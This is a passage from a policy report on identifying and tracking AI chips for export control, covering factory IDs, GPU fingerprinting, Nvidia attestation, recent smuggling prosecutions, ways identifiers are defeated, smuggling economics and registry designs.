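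An inspector can read an ECID by connecting an inexpensive adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board. The chip needs power, but no one has to open its package or start an operating system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia disables this test connection on its recent GPUs when they are in confidential mode, which protects a customer's data from the data centre's operator. The same mode supports the signed identity checks described below, so an inspector who wanted to read the ECID and run those checks would probably have to reset the chip in between.

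### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip without anyone writing a number into it. Even chips of the same design have tiny differences in their wires and transistors, which make some signals arrive slightly earlier or later. A PUF measures these differences and turns them into a fingerprint. Designers can also derive a secret key from this fingerprint after correcting the few bits that vary between readings.

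A useful fingerprint has to be almost the same each time someone measures a chip, and clearly different from the fingerprints of other chips. If fingerprints are made of random bits, those of two chips should ideally differ in half the bits, or 128 bits for a 256-bit fingerprint. Repeat readings of one chip should differ in far fewer.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested fingerprinting on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, using only software. An H200 contains 132 groups of processing units. All the groups race to read a shared counter and add one to it, so the value each group reads shows its place in the order of arrival. Small physical differences make some groups tend to arrive earlier. The program repeats the race many times and joins the results into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

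To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel subtract one list from the other, entry by entry, and add up the sizes of the differences. The match is the registered fingerprint with the smallest total. They ran the program ten times on each GPU at each of two settings, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and the other two as the test.

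A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 97.3 to 99.5. Keeping the better match from two runs gave 100 per cent accuracy, with an interval of 98.5 to 100. That interval still allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean 150 wrong identifications in a data centre of 10,000 chips. The real figure could be higher, because 10,000 candidates offer many more chances of a close but wrong match than the 24 in the experiment. A registry would usually know which chip to expect and could compare the result with that chip's record alone. It would then need a threshold for how close a match must be, which this experiment did not set.

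If the test never changed, an owner could record the fingerprint once, move the GPU, and send the recording at the next check. Tee and Happel therefore start each test with a number called a seed, which determines the delays in the race and which processing units take part. In another test on 8 GPUs, 16 seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. The verifier must keep each seed secret until the check and use it only once.

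Registration is slow because the verifier has to measure every chip with every future seed before the chip leaves the factory. Checking a chip once a week for five years requires 260 seeds. With eight 2.9-second runs per seed, the measurements take about 1.7 hours per chip. This is much slower than printing a label, but it may be acceptable for a product that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The other uncertainty is whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each processing group in a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. They took 358 readings from an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer card, over six hours at full load. Access times of about 350 clock cycles typically varied by 0.09 cycles, and every timing map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first.

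That stability is impressive, but six hours is a small part of a chip's working life of several years. Alpay and Alpay also report telling two GPUs apart with 100 per cent accuracy, but the two were different products with different numbers of processing groups. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can tell apart GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel did test a single model, but they left the effects of temperature, transport and switching the power off for later work. For now, fingerprints are promising as a second check on a chip's identity, but they do not replace a serial number or a key.

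### How a chip proves which chip it is

A device key is a secret number inside one chip that the chip uses to sign messages. It comes with a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to make one. Attestation uses the pair to establish which chip is answering:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a secret key *sk* and signs a certificate for the matching public key *pk*.
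2. The verifier picks a fresh random number *r* and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip returns a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *r*), with its certificate.
4. The verifier uses *pk* to check that *s* is a valid signature on *r*. It then checks the certificate, the certificate of whoever signed that one, and so on up to the maker's own.

A copied serial-number sticker passes a visual check because the inspector only compares the printed number with a list. US prosecutors allege that men connected with Super Micro exploited this by putting such stickers on dummy servers.

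A copied answer fails attestation. Suppose a smuggler records the chip's signature on an old random number, ships the chip to a forbidden buyer, and sends the recording at the next check. The verifier has chosen a new *r*, and the old signature is not valid for it. If *r* has 256 bits and the smuggler has recorded a billion answers, the chance that one of them matches the new *r* is about one in 10^68. The smuggler could still succeed by extracting the secret key or by forwarding *r* to the real chip over a network.

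Nvidia's version has two keys. Much of the system is secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) works out the details for the H100 from Nvidia's patents, its public driver code and experiments. Nvidia burns the first key, the device identity key, into fuses when it makes the silicon, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. When the GPU starts, it produces the second key, the attestation key, by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the answers. Because the attestation key depends on the firmware, it can change after an update, so a registry should record the device identity certificate.

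The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its own keys, and the driver supplies the other three, which cover Nvidia's provisioning authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root authority. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own. Otherwise, someone who had tampered with the driver could invent a root and a chain of false certificates beneath it. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

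Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier reports, including whether the random number matched, whether the signature was valid, the GPU's model and a device ID. The list does not include the serial number on the board, so an inspector needs Nvidia's records to confirm that a valid signature came from the GPU with that serial number.

The system is already in commercial use. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for a single GPU is the same on Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation. Other companies can also act as the verifier. For example, Intel (2026) offers a service that checks H100s and B200s together with the server's main processor. A foreign government might prefer an independent verifier, although the certificates would still trace back to Nvidia.

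Nvidia built attestation to reassure customers who send private data to a rented GPU, not to help export inspectors. It depends on confidential mode, which also requires a recent Intel or AMD processor with matching security features. Alpay and Alpay point out that many rented GPUs offer no attestation at all. The chip must also be installed and running, so attestation cannot check chips in a sealed crate, where a printed number is still the only practical identifier.

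### Which part should count as the chip?

A chip law would need to designate one piece of hardware to carry the legal serial number, as the Gun Control Act does with a gun's frame or receiver. The candidates are the server, the board, the package and the die.

The server's serial number is the easiest to inspect but the worst choice for tracking GPUs. An owner could sell the GPUs, keep the much cheaper case and still show an inspector the right number. Legitimate repairs would also make the record wrong, because technicians replace failed GPUs without changing the server's number.

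Other devices in a server also have keys. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network card, the BlueField-3, whose certificate Nvidia writes into protected memory during production. Nvidia also ships its network switch trays with a signing key installed. A rule would therefore have to require the signature to come from the GPU, since another device in the server could also produce a valid one.

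The board is a better choice, since it already has a printed number that software can also read. But a well-equipped workshop can remove a GPU package from one board and solder it to another. If the board held the legal identity, the GPU would get a new identity with its new board, while the old board would keep a valid number and could hide a second GPU. ATF's rule on replacement frames exists to prevent the same trick. Also, when a board holds several GPUs under one serial number, an owner could remove one GPU and leave the number in place.

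At the other extreme, the die does the computing and has the identifiers that are hardest to change. It would be a good choice for a serial number if every GPU had only one die, but newer packages often have more. Alpay and Alpay detected this from timing alone on Nvidia's B200, whose 148 processing groups fell into two sets of 74. Access took about 278 clock cycles within a die and 308 between dies. Wccftech describes AMD's MI350 as a 3D chiplet design, which combines several smaller dies in one package. The memory in a package is made of more dies, usually from another company.

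If the law required a serial number on every die, a B200 would count as two regulated items and an AMD chip as many more, although no customer can use the dies separately. ATF's solution for two-piece frames is to put the same number on both halves. That would not work for ECIDs, because dies from different places on a wafer have different numbers by design. A registry would instead have to record which dies are in the same chip.

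The package is the best equivalent of a firearm's receiver. It is the smallest unit a buyer can use, and it keeps the GPU dies and their memory together through most repairs. Taking it apart is difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Nvidia's software already treats the package as one item. Alpay and Alpay, for example, list a single UUID for all 148 processing groups of their B200. The law could define the package as the regulated chip and use its device key as proof of identity. The registry could also list the ECIDs of its dies and the serial number of its current board, so inspectors would still have a number to read by eye.

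A GPU moved to a new board or server during a repair would keep its identity, and the owner would update the record. If Nvidia replaced a broken GPU, the new one would have a different key, so the registry would have to close the old entry and open another. Unlike the number on a replacement gun frame, the old key should not carry over to the new chip, because a key the maker can copy into a second chip no longer identifies the first.

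Nvidia repairs certain Hopper GPUs by blowing more fuses inside the package to permanently disable faulty memory channels, which lets customers keep chips they would otherwise have to return. The repair changed the measurements in the attestation report, and five versions of Nvidia's driver did not recognise the new values, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation. Nvidia issued an advisory explaining that these failures did not indicate a security problem. A registry should therefore treat a wrong key as evidence of a different chip, but an unexpected measurement only as a reason to check what has changed.

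A GPU that no longer works cannot produce a cryptographic signature, whereas a broken pistol still has a legible number on its frame. An owner who had sold a chip to a smuggler could report that it had failed, and no electronic test would disprove this. The registry would have to ask for the failed chip, and its package would need a durable printed mark that an inspector could match to the record without powering the chip on.

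## How are chip identifiers defeated, and how resistant must they be?

In the main smuggling cases so far, prosecutors have described moved stickers, covered barcodes, forged leases and false customers, but have not accused anyone of tampering with silicon. These methods cost little and suited the checks the smugglers expected.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with sending Nvidia-powered servers to China through a front customer. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Super Micro, a California server builder. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, states that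 every fact in the indictment is an allegation.

According to prosecutors, a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", ordered the servers and claimed to be their final user. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China from late April to mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the diversion in other periods.

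Because Company-1 could not show auditors servers that had already left, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, in warehouses where the real ones were supposed to be. They used some for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and reused some of those for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes.

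The number of dummies is plausible. At the price of Megaspeed's imports, an eight-chip server costs about $270,000, so $2.5 billion would buy roughly 9,000. An FBI official quoted in the release said only "hundreds" of servers were diverted, which is too few to account for even the $510 million. The New York prosecutors' version, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead.

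The alleged deception went beyond the stickers, and a better identifier would have helped only if the person checking it was honest. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

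Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. A guilty plea to conspiracy does not confirm every detail of an indictment, so the hair dryer and the thousands of dummies remain allegations. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

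Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). By October, Chang had not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

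### New labels in New Jersey

An earlier network hid real chips instead of displaying fake ones. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Prosecutors also charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran a Beijing IT company's American subsidiary.

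The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong alleges that he hired "engineers", supposedly to test goods in warehouses but actually to hide the Nvidia labels. Members of a group chat called "stick labels in warehouses" measured a chip so that two new labels would cover its barcode and the Nvidia trademark. The new labels carried the name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented brand, and described the goods as adapters. The boxes had new serial numbers and QR codes, and someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape. Export forms also described the goods as adapters and listed them as needing no licence.

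An undercover agent visited the warehouse on 12 May 2025, after a tip, and saw two workers changing labels, which one of them said was for "export purposes". Agents removed the goods the next day, and the owners concluded that the undercover agent had stolen them. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Yuan, the owners sent six people to inspect the goods before paying $1 million to get them back. The inspectors carried photographs of the disguised boards and an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards, each holding eight GPUs. The smugglers could therefore still track their own stock despite the false labels.

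BIS detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment. Agents identified most of it, but the complaint lists 23 Nvidia baseboards as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The agents' best clues to where the goods came from were an invoice on one pallet and two shipping documents among the discarded packaging.

Yuan was allegedly more cautious with a separate shipment of 85 older A100 chips. He agreed that an employee could remove the Nvidia labels but did not want false ones on the boxes, because they might look suspicious. The employee was already helping the government and gave the labels to agents, who followed the shipment to another warehouse. By then it had false labels describing the chips as "contactor controllers". In both shipments, informants led the agents to the chips.

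### False customers in Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors brought charges in August 2026 over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The nine accused include an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. (フォーカス台湾's *中国に転売禁止のサーバーを転売 エヌビディア社員ら8人を起訴＝基隆地検／台湾* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency, counts eight.)

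Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 systems only to approved buyers, who had to promise not to resell them to forbidden customers, and it required a site visit for orders of eight or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on a report by the trade newspaper Digitimes. Flying Tiger Tech, a trading firm, reportedly gained approval and declared that it would use all 130 servers in Taiwan. It bought them through a listed distributor, which shielded it from some of Super Micro's scrutiny.

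Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the chips' release. They allege that some defendants created fake websites and gave false information. None of the reported charges involves a false serial number. The servers could have carried correct, unforgeable numbers to China, because the alleged false entry was the customer's name.

### Six ways to defeat an identifier

The table ranks the main attacks roughly from easiest to hardest. The costs for labels and insiders are rough estimates from criminal cases, and the other entries follow from how each identifier works.

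| Attack | Skill | Cost per chip | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or covered labels | Almost none | About $10 | Damaged labels; electronic numbers that do not match |
| False software reports | Programming | Near zero after the first | Often none on the chip; a signed answer would contradict the report |
| Insiders who change records | A trusted position | Up to about $32,000 in Taiwan | Messages, access logs and other companies' records |
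| Swapped boards | Expert electronics repair | Workshop labour and some ruined chips | Solder marks; a board number that does not match the chip's key |
| Stolen keys | Expert knowledge or inside access | High for one key, low if a theft yields many | Perhaps none until two devices use the same key |
| Altered silicon | A specialist laboratory | High for every chip | Signs that someone opened the package |

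The estimate for labels is based on Gong's group chat, where a member reported finishing 60 units on 29 April 2025. These were apparently baseboards, which would have held 480 GPUs. Assuming, generously, that ten people each earned $500 that day, the labour would have cost about $10 per chip. The Wire China reports that Hsu ordered 2,400 H100 and H200 chips for $55.6 million, or about $23,000 each. The disguise would have cost less than 0.05 per cent of that price.

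Switching on the dummy servers would have exposed them, since they did not work. But a smuggler who expected that test could display a cheaper server that did work and edit its inventory list to name newer chips. Five-year-old A100 servers were selling in China for up to $82,000 in June 2026, after their price had tripled (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). That is a small fraction of the price of a B300 server. To detect the substitution, an inspector would need to measure the chips' speed or obtain a signed response from each one.

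Insiders need no technical skill if their job already gives them access. The Taiwanese defendants allegedly made more than NT$600 million on 74 servers, or about $256,000 per server and $32,000 per GPU. They would have had to share that money, so these figures are an upper limit on what any one insider received. Factory insiders pose the same risk. According to nacicankaya, Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. Copying files is different from altering them, but someone with the right access might do either.

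As a remedy, nacicankaya suggests that TSMC publish a short mathematical fingerprint of its list of chip IDs without revealing the list. Changing even one entry would change the fingerprint, so an insider could no longer edit the list unnoticed. The method is cheap and sound, but it cannot expose an entry that was already false when TSMC published the fingerprint. It also would not have helped in Taiwan, where the alleged lie was about the buyer.

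Someone who steals a chip's device key can make other hardware pass as that chip. The damage is small if the thief must attack each chip separately, and much greater if the thief copies a whole batch of keys at the factory. Theft of a key that the maker uses to sign certificates would be worst, because the thief could certify any number of fake chips. The maker could revoke the stolen key after discovering the theft, but honest owners' chips would then need new certificates.

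Altering the silicon is the hardest attack. nacicankaya explains that a forger would have to open the package and rebuild microscopic circuits to change one factory-written ID into another. A laboratory could later look for damaged surfaces, mismatched materials and chemical residue. The evidence for the residue check is thin, since nacicankaya found no published study that tested it on tampered chips.

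### What if the signatures themselves fail?

In attestation, a chip proves its identity by signing a random number. This is safe only while no one can work out the chip's secret key from the matching public key. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures of any AI chip. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

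If someone did break the signature scheme in a chip, the stolen-key row of the table would change completely. A forger could calculate the secret keys of many chips from their certificates, at little cost per chip, without touching the chips or leaving physical evidence. Lawmakers have never had to plan for anything similar with guns, because a person with a file can remove only one serial number at a time.

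Replacing a broken signature scheme would be difficult for chips already in use. A firmware update cannot replace Nvidia's device identity key, because the key is stored in fuses. A chip might be able to create a second key under a newer standard and use the old key to sign a certificate for it. That certificate would be trustworthy only if the chip signed it before anyone could forge the old key's signatures. A regulator that relies on attestation should therefore ask makers to support the newer standards early and keep printed numbers and factory IDs in the registry as a fallback.

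### What must alteration cost?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can beat it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That is the right standard for deciding whether a check is worth having. But to stop smuggling, an identifier must make altering the chip cost smugglers more, counting the risk of getting caught, than they earn from smuggling it.

For each chip, let *B* be the purchase price, *S* the price in China, *K* the cost of transport and middlemen, and *c* the cost of altering the identifier. Let *p* be the chance that officials seize the chip before the sale, and *F* the resulting fine. The smuggler receives *S* only if the chip gets through, so the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*S* − *B* − *K* − *c* − *pF*. Smuggling loses money when

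*c* + *p*(*S* + *F*) > *S* − *B* − *K*.

B300 prices show how demanding this test has become. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), puts the US factory price of a server at about $550,000 and gives asking prices in Shenzhen from April to October 2026. In December, 方 (2026) reported a price of $3 million in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, citing the South China Morning Post. The table assumes eight chips per server and 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Its last column gives the chance of seizure at which smuggling stops being profitable, assuming no fine and no cost for transport or altering the identifier.

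| 2026 | Asking price per server | Price per chip | Margin per chip | Break-even chance of seizure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April | 5.5–7 million yuan | $117,000 | $48,000 | 41% |
| September | 15 million yuan | $280,000 | $211,000 | 75% |
| October | 17 million yuan | $317,000 | $248,000 | 78% |
| December | $3 million | $375,000 | $306,000 | 82% |

At December's price, officials would have to seize more than 80 per cent of the chips. An identifier that cost $50,000 per chip to defeat would lower that share only to 68 per cent. Even altering the silicon might be profitable, because if one attempt in five ruined the chip, the average loss per attempt would be $75,000, about a quarter of the margin.

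These figures probably overstate what smugglers earn. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found asking prices as high as $3.4 million, five to six times US prices, but servers may not sell at those prices. Caijing describes a middleman who spent almost two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal, and resellers told the South China Morning Post that the servers were out of stock. The Taiwanese defendants' alleged profit of about $32,000 per chip was much closer to April's margin than to December's. If smugglers sold chips at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, Epoch AI's more modest figure, the break-even chance of seizure would be between 33 and 50 per cent.

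Fines make more difference than stronger identifiers. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. If smugglers expected to pay that in full, the break-even chance of seizure at December's price would fall from 82 to 31 per cent. But a shell company abroad may have no assets to collect. People also fear prison, which is hard to express in dollars. Hsu faced up to ten years.

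An inspector who finds dummy servers after the real ones have gone to China cannot seize the chips, so the smugglers keep the money and risk only the penalty. If altering identifiers costs little and the fine is twice the gain, the authorities would have to catch and collect from more than half of the smugglers to make smuggling unprofitable on average.

At current prices, an identifier can pass this test by itself only if defeating it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars per chip. A more realistic requirement is that the identifier be expensive to forge in bulk and show signs of tampering, so that each inspection has a high chance of finding a missing chip. Smugglers will also choose the cheapest route, so if a false customer costs less than a forged key, making the key harder to forge will not reduce smuggling much.

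### Erasing a number or forging a valid one

Someone who commits a crime with a gun usually wants to keep the police from tracing it, and an unreadable serial number is enough for that. A chip smuggler often has to get the chip past customs and also hide its absence from the declared address. No American inspector is likely to read the chip's number once it is in a Chinese data centre, but an inspector may expect to find that number at the declared address. Erasing the number doesn't help with that inspection, because the smuggler needs to show an object with the right number on it.

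Gong's network faced the first problem and the Super Micro defendants allegedly faced the second. The serial numbers on the SANDKYAN boxes were invented and would not have matched Nvidia's records, but customs officers had no reason to check those records for an adapter. The dummies in the Super Micro case needed numbers that matched the inspectors' list. A copied number passes that check until someone finds the same number on a second object.

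A number on a printed label is almost as easy to forge as to erase, but a factory-written electronic ID or a device key is much easier to damage than to forge. Electronic identifiers therefore suit inspectors confirming that a chip is still present, but only if the rules count a chip without a working identifier as missing until its owner accounts for it.

### Can an erased chip be identified again?

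Removing a chip's labels destroys much less information than filing down a gun's only serial number, because the chip's electronic identifiers remain. If the 23 unknown baseboards in New Jersey worked, investigators could probably have identified them by connecting them to a suitable server. The complaint does not mention any attempt to do this.

An investigator may also be able to reconstruct a spoiled factory ID. A blown fuse reads as 1 and a vandal cannot restore it, so every 1 in the original is still there. Suppose a maker gives every valid ID exactly 32 ones, and an investigator finds 34. Two must be false, which leaves (34 × 33) ÷ 2 = 561 possible originals. The maker's records would rule out any that it never issued, much as a gun maker's records narrow down a partial serial number. But if the vandal blew every fuse, all the digits would be 1 and the investigator could not recover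 any of the original ID from them.

Even then, a working chip would have the kind of timing fingerprint that Tee and Happel measured, which a smuggler could not simply scrape off. The fingerprint would help only if it proved durable and someone had recorded it before the sale. Chips already on the market have no such record.

The other dies in the package may also have factory IDs. If the maker recorded which dies it packaged together, one surviving ID would be enough to identify the rest, so a smuggler would have to find and spoil them all.

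Re-identification is therefore more likely to work for chips than for guns, provided that the maker kept the right records and investigators have the chip. Police often recover a gun near the crime, but a smuggled chip usually ends up in a country that will not hand it over. The method would therefore mostly help with shipments that officials intercept, where it could still reveal which reseller supplied the chips.

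### Is it illegal to alter a chip's identifier?

None of the charges in the American cases was for changing a serial number. Prosecutors charged the three men in the Super Micro case with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each. The complaints against Gong and Yuan also concern smuggling and export violations, and present the relabelling as evidence of a plan to commit them.

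The smuggling statute applies to anyone who helps conceal goods before export, but only if that person knows the export would be illegal. One of the workers in New Jersey told agents that Gong had never explained why the boxes needed new labels. The worker suspected that "it was not a good thing" and had heard in videos that such chips could not go to China. Agents arrested him for entering the United States illegally. If knowingly hiding a chip's identifier were an offence, prosecutors would not need to prove what he knew about export law.

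Mobile phones offer a closer precedent than guns for an offence of this kind. Every phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). Each genuine iPhone has both a unique IMEI and a unique serial number, according to a Department of Justice indictment concerning Apple's trademarks. Networks can use the IMEI to block a stolen phone, but thieves could make blocked phones usable again by changing it, so the United Kingdom passed the Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002.

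The Act makes it a crime to change a phone's unique identifier or interfere with its operation, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The manufacturer and anyone with its written consent are exempt. It is also a crime to possess or supply equipment for changing identifiers while intending that it be used unlawfully or knowing that it will be. Parliament later extended the law to people who offer to change identifiers. Unlike section 922(k) of US gun law, the Act does not punish a person merely for owning a phone with a changed number.

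A chip law could combine the two approaches. The British offence would cover people who stick on labels, edit firmware or extract keys. Its requirement of intent would protect laboratories that use the same equipment to investigate faults. A possession offence would cover dealers who knowingly stock altered chips. The exemption for manufacturers would need tighter wording, because the alleged key figure in Taiwan worked for Nvidia. It should require a recorded decision by the company, so that one employee could not consent alone.

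Such a law would work best in places like the New Jersey warehouse, where American agents can make arrests. It would do little about a workshop in Shenzhen, because the United States could act only against the people and companies within its reach that supplied the chips.

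## What records would turn chip numbers into tracking?

Governments could link a chip's number to its holder by having each seller keep sales records and open them on request, as American gun dealers do, or by requiring sellers to report every sale to a central registry.

### Sellers' books or a central registry?

An investigator who relies on sellers' records reads a chip's number, asks Nvidia who bought it, asks that buyer who bought it next, and continues until she reaches the current holder or a company that can't or won't answer. This system costs little until a trace is needed, because companies keep sales records anyway. But the search gets less reliable with every resale. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of having the record and handing it over, the investigator would get past two companies 81 per cent of the time, but past five only 59 per cent of the time.

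A more serious problem is that she needs a chip to start with. American police recover hundreds of thousands of guns a year, each with a number they can try to trace. A smuggled chip usually ends up in a Chinese data centre that no American inspector will enter, so in most cases no one will have a number to look up.

With a registry, an inspector can start from a place instead of a recovered chip. If the registry lists 4,000 chips at an address in Malaysia, she can go there, look for them and discover that some are missing without anyone first finding them in China. This is the main reason to prefer a registry for chips, even though the United States has managed without one for most guns.

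If a company sells a chip without reporting it, the registry keeps the old entry, and nothing in the registry shows that the entry is now false. Governments could require both the seller and the buyer to report each transfer, so that a report from only one of them would stand out. That would catch mistakes and lies by one party, but if both companies agreed not to report, someone would have to check the chips to discover the transfer.

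A system could also combine the two designs. The registry could hold only each chip's number, holder and address, while sellers keep contracts and prices in their own records, which investigators could request when they had a reason to.

### What the proposals would record

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit included chip records in a plan to let governments check whether others were obeying rules on training large AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to explain the snapshots to an inspector. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain, because inspectors cannot examine the snapshots on a chip they don't know about.

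Sastry and colleagues proposed a simpler record in 2024. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to an international registry. Governments could use the registry to see how much computing power each country and company had, but it would not record what anyone did with the chips.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, mainly so that it can pick chips at random and ask to see them. Ideally the registry would include resales between foreign companies, but they doubt that every government would cooperate. nacicankaya describes another design, which Zhang and Guin published in 2019. Each company in the supply chain would sign a chip's factory ID when it passed the chip on, creating a series of signed handovers from the factory to the data centre. This could work without a central database, but an investigator would notice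 a missing handover only if she knew to look for it.

| Proposal | What the record would hold | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The current owner of every numbered chip | Owners, in real time |
| Shavit | Chip holdings, plus snapshots of the chips' work | Chip makers and data centre owners |
| Sastry and colleagues | Every transfer of a chip | Producers, sellers and resellers |
| Zhang and Guin | A signed handover for each factory ID | Each company in the supply chain |
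| Avellar and Grunewald | Serial numbers and owners | Exporters and, where possible, re-exporters |

O'Keefe's version would be the most useful and the hardest to run, because every owner in the world would have to keep reporting. Avellar and Grunewald limited themselves to measures that BIS could introduce within about a year. A registry of U.S. exports fits that limit much better than a worldwide registry.

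### A factory record that no one can quietly change

Inspectors cannot use a registry that begins with the first sale to find a chip that left the factory without a record. They would need the factory's own list, and the fingerprint that nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish would reveal any later changes to it. The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, a structure built with a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length. Changing the data changes the string, and no one can feasibly find different data that give the same string.

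Suppose TSMC has made four chips, with IDs *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*:

1. It hashes each ID, which gives *a* = *H*(*A*), *b* = *H*(*B*), *c* = *H*(*C*) and *d* = *H*(*D*).
2. It hashes the results in pairs, which gives *e* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *f* = *H*(*c*, *d*).
3. It hashes those two together and publishes only the result, the root *r* = *H*(*e*, *f*).

If an insider later changes *C* in TSMC's database, then *c*, *f* and *r* all change, and the database no longer matches the published root. TSMC can also prove that *C* was on the original list without showing anyone the rest. It gives an inspector *C*, *d* and *e*. The inspector computes *c* from *C*, then *f* from *c* and *d*, then *r* from *e* and *f*, and compares *r* with the published root. Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one chip among a million needs 20 hashes.

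The root reveals nothing about the chips, and TSMC could add IDs in batches of undisclosed size to hide its production volume. But factory IDs follow a regular pattern of lot, wafer and position, so an inspector who receives *d* in a proof could discover *D* by hashing every plausible ID until one matched *d*. TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number to each ID before hashing it.

The technique is well tested. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates in Merkle trees since 2013. nacicankaya argues that TSMC should act soon, because people will trust a root created before a dispute more than one created during it.

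The proposal would help export enforcement little, since none of the known smuggling cases involved a change to TSMC's records. It would matter more under a treaty, when one government might suspect another of hiding chips and would want to know how many exist. nacicankaya considers it contrived to worry that the list was false from the start, because a government would have had to pressure TSMC before anyone cared about the list. This argument is good for chips that TSMC has already made, but weaker for chips it makes after a treaty gives governments a motive to cheat. China would also have to obtain the same commitment from its own foundries.

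### Following the paperwork

Once a record exists, someone has to compare it with the world. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks, six of which concern where a chip is. The table treats their two kinds of video inspection as one:

| Check | Effectiveness | Main cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Staff time, which software can reduce | Forged papers |
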